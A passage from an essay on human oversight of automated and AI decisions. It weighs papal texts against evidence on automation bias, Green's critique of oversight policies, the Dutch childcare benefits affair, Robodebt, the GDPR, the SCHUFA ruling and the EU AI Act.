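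The texts admit that some systems are opaque, and they are consistent if this is a reason to keep such systems out of some jobs. On that reading, a weapon whose workings nobody can reconstruct fails the requirement in paragraph 200, even if officers sign for it. If the texts instead allowed any opaque system as long as somebody signed, they would hold people responsible for things those people could not have known. The first reading is fairer, and paragraph 46 of the note supports it by calling for algorithms that are transparent in their operation. Trębski is more accommodating. He thinks full transparency is hard to achieve with deep neural networks, and he would weigh it against good results and keep systematic records of what the systems do.

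### Experiments on automation bias

Even an overseer who understands a system may accept its output when they should question it, a tendency called automation bias. Psychologists first studied this bias in aviation, where they found that crews followed wrong advice from machines and missed problems the machines had not flagged.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Radiology*, 2023) reports the best-known medical experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next forty, twelve were wrong.

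| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced readers were wrong more than half the time. But the researchers had made up the suggestions, with far more errors than a real product would make, and no patient's health depended on the answers. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the study also had no comparison group of radiologists working without AI. The experiment therefore shows that bad advice can mislead skilled people, but not how often this happens in a clinic.

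A smaller study suggests that experience matters more. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers examine 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. With so few readers, one expert who was unusually resistant to the AI's suggestions could account for much of the difference. If experience does protect people, though, a profession that loses its skill also loses the people best able to oversee the AI.

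*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez 2026) reviews other recent experiments on commonly proposed safeguards. One safeguard is to have a person examine whatever the machine flags. In an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service, median sensitivity on cancers that the AI had missed fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it, because the absence of a flag misled the readers. Another safeguard is training. Forty-four physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy still reasoned worse when a language model gave them erroneous advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not fully protect them.

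*Bias in the Loop (2025)* reports that people reviewing an AI's suggested labels corrected it less often when a correction took extra work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment of this kind with 2,784 participants, in which people with more favourable attitudes to AI also corrected it less. An office that makes its staff fill in a form for every override, but not for every approval, should therefore expect few overrides.

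Sánchez also describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice from either an AI or a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy about equally in both cases, so machines may not be the real cause of such errors. A junior doctor who defers to a consultant may be making the same mistake.

People can also trust a machine too little. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues for the European Commission's research centre, describes an experiment with 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs, and their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants performed. One group had no AI, one used a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and one used a "generic" AI that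 favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those with an AI which kind it was.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Without AI they had favoured women, but with the generic AI they discriminated against women. They also ignored much of the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two points higher, they picked that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

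Thirteen of them also gave interviews. They saw their role as representing their employer, put the company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for guidance on when to override the AI. Giving people the authority to refuse has little effect if they don't think refusing is part of their job. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

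### When checking adds mistakes

An overseer can leave an accurate system with more errors than it had. Let *e* be the share of cases the system gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that she catches, and *f* the share of correct results that she wrongly overturns. She reduces the number of errors only if

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

In the earlier example, the system for the benefits office got 5 claims in 100 wrong. If an official catches 3 of those errors but overturns 4 of the 95 correct results, the final decisions contain 6 errors, one more than the system would have made alone. If engineers then cut the system's error rate to 1 in 100 and she still catches 60 per cent of its errors, she does more harm than good once she overturns more than about six in every thousand correct results. The system's improvement has made her job harder, even though she is as careful as before.

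Something similar seems to have happened in a trial with 50 American physicians, which Sánchez also reviews. Physicians with access to GPT-4, a model long since superseded, scored 76 per cent on difficult written cases, while those without it scored 74 per cent. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little from it. They may have written poor prompts, or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression.

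Checking is more useful when it is easy. In the Swedish screening trial, radiologists with AI support found more cancers, and Sánchez suggests this is because the software marks a spot that the radiologist can simply look at. A doctor checking a whole diagnosis has to redo most of the reasoning. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it would account for the results of both trials.

But a court has to do more than predict accurately, and counting the overrides that were followed by reoffending may treat a judge's mercy as an error. This is a good reason not to judge a court by the formula above, but it supports human oversight only if overseers really do exercise mercy or conscience. Judges who follow the score without thinking, or override it out of prejudice, exercise neither.

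### Green's review of oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on how people should oversee algorithms in government. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that evidence supports none of these approaches.

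An agency can escape the restriction on "solely" automated decisions by having someone rubber-stamp the results. American judges do have discretion, but they often use it badly. In several jurisdictions they have overridden recommendations to release defendants, and have treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green found no document that precisely defined "meaningful" oversight, though it is usually said to include authority to override the algorithm, an explanation of how it works, and attention to all the relevant information. He argues that explanations often make people trust wrong answers more, and that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

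He also argues that oversight policies shift blame down to front-line staff. Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers did investigate badly, but their mistakes made it easier to overlook that the chief and the companies had chosen to use a tool that almost never gave the right answer.

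The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, whom Green cites, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact. In a well-known example, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. According to The Parliament Magazine, the car alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late for anyone to react. The operator had been looking at her phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors decided that Uber had no criminal liability. The operator was at fault, but Uber had given her the tedious job of watching a car that drove itself almost all the time.

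The Catholic bioethicist David Kirchhoffer told OSV News (2026) that people risk "giving up their moral responsibility to AI or having it taken from them". Green's cases show a different danger, which is that people can lose most of their control over a decision and still remain fully responsible for it.

Naming an overseer can still help. Thomas Dratsch, who led the mammogram study, told the Radiological Society of North America that people who feel accountable for their own decisions may be less prone to automation bias. That could help a radiologist who has time to look again, though it could not have helped anyone who had only 0.2 seconds.

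Green's conclusion that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms is somewhat too general. He acknowledges an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Deference can also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI (2026)* cites a study of Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back to their earlier habits, a change that an experiment lasting an afternoon could not have detected. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making (2026)*, an experiment on parole decisions, found that explanations about fairness helped. Green is still right that a government relying on oversight should have evidence that it works for that task, and most of the governments he reviewed offered none.

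### The Dutch benefits affair and Robodebt

Experiments isolate one decision at a time, but official inquiries can show what happens to oversight inside a large organisation, where ministers want results and staff have targets.

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare allowance. For years it reclaimed a whole year's allowance, which could come to tens of thousands of euros, over small mistakes such as a missing document. It also wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters. A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials under oath and concluded in its December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), that the State had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The government resigned a month later.

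A computer model gave claims a risk score, and officials reviewed the claims with the highest scores by hand. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model had unlawfully used Dutch nationality as one of its indicators. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the reviewing official received no information about why a score was high. These officials were identifiable and had formal authority, but they could not tell whether a high score reflected a suspicious claim or bias in the model.

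Better oversight of the model would not have prevented most of the harm. The committee also blamed a harsh law, the ministers who pressed for action against fraud, and the administrative judges who had upheld the full repayments. The model's score affected whose file an official opened, but people had decided that a small mistake should cost a family a year's allowance, so an official working entirely by hand could have ruined the same family.

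Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used arithmetic rather than AI. The welfare agency took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. A student might earn 13,000 dollars in six months of work, then claim benefits for six months and truthfully report no income. Averaging would make it look as if she had earned 500 dollars every fortnight, so she would appear to owe money. Staff had previously investigated such mismatches, for instance by asking employers for pay records. The scheme removed much of that work and left people to prove the figure wrong, sometimes years later.

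A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The government had claimed at least 1.7 billion Australian dollars from more than 430,000 people. Departmental lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income this way would not be lawful. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The agency did not challenge those rulings, the tribunal did not publish them, and the scheme continued for everyone who had not appealed.

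Robodebt is weak evidence about automation bias, because often no official examined the decisions closely enough for that bias to arise. It is much better evidence that an organisation can ignore people who object. Inquiries can uncover this kind of failure because they can compel testimony and read internal advice. But governments set up inquiries after disasters, not to study offices where clerks caught the errors. Two scandals therefore cannot show how often oversight fails, or whether the same agencies would have done better without computers.

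### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give her own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article so that a company could automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could make it.

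In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a token human reviewer. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a score, and a lender had then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have to answer fully to her, since the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA could say it had not made the decision.

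This is close to Francis's worry about letting a machine decide while a judge still signs the order. Under the ruling, it matters who makes the decision, not only who signs it. But it is unclear how closely a lender may follow a score before drawing "strongly" on it. Regulators' guidance, which Green criticises, classes a decision as automated if staff agree with the system too often. A clerk could pass that test by occasionally overruling good advice. It would be better to ask what she looked at and whether she would have noticed a mistake.

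The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, comes closer to the papal requirements. Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively while the systems are in use. The overseer must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features, at least two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

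Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is a modest demand, given that 20 hours of training did not protect the 44 physicians from that bias. The article sets no minimum time per case. The Act exempts military systems, so it does not apply to the weapons about which Leo XIV is strictest.

These duties have not yet taken effect. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced AI models are becoming harder to oversee.

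### Which safeguards meet the papal standard

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives two conditions for real human responsibility. The system's behaviour must respond to people's reasons, and people must be able to trace that behaviour to someone who understood and could influence it. The Dutch official who reviewed an unexplained score does not meet the second condition. She could be blamed for a wrong decision without understanding how the system had singled out the claim.

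Better-designed review can help such an official. One method is to have her decide before she sees the machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool (2026)* summarises research showing that this reduces over-reliance, and that explanations help when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone. Supervisors can also test whether officials catch errors. Airport security software adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of ordinary luggage to see whether screeners notice them, and a benefits office could slip known errors into an official's files. Sánchez proposes that hospitals study how often doctors disagree with AI, and how well they perform without it, as possible signs of safety.

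An official who decides before seeing the machine's output saves her employer little labour, because the machine only provides a second opinion. For a deportation or an air strike, the papal standard requires roughly this procedure. An agency that buys software to cut staff will not want to work this way. If it gives one reviewer 200 files in an eight-hour day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each, which is too little time to form a judgment about a person, however well her screen is designed.

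Hearing appeals after a decision costs less than reviewing it beforehand, and Leo XIV seems to accept appeals for loans and jobs. Green objects that the injured person must start the process, often without the money or knowledge to do so, and that the harm continues while she waits. Under Robodebt, people won their appeals but the scheme continued. An appeal therefore meets the standard only if the reviewer can reverse the decision in time and a successful appeal makes the agency look for the same mistake in the cases of people who did not appeal.

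Group review can find faults that no individual overseer could see. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Sánchez explains that doctors had not noticed how poor the program was because they saw its alerts one patient at a time. Green wants this kind of scrutiny before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would have to justify its choice in writing, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain public approval.

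This would put responsibility on the people who choose the system, and paragraph 105 of the encyclical suggests that much of it belongs with them. But a committee that approves a deportation program has not judged each person the program later selects. Having several people review each case would help with that only if they work separately. If two clerks each miss 20 per cent of wrongful refusals and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 4 per cent. If both start from the same score, they could both miss close to 20 per cent, and each may assume that the other has checked.

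The remaining option is not to automate the decision at all. Green argues that an agency that would not trust an algorithm without human oversight should not expect that oversight to make the algorithm trustworthy. Leo XIV has already concluded, for different reasons, that lethal decisions should not be automated. In other areas, avoiding automation has a drawback, since the Swedish women whose screening had no AI support were more likely to have a cancer missed. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone will judge a case properly. If an immigration office gives up its software but hires no more staff, its officers will still sign papers they have not had time to read.
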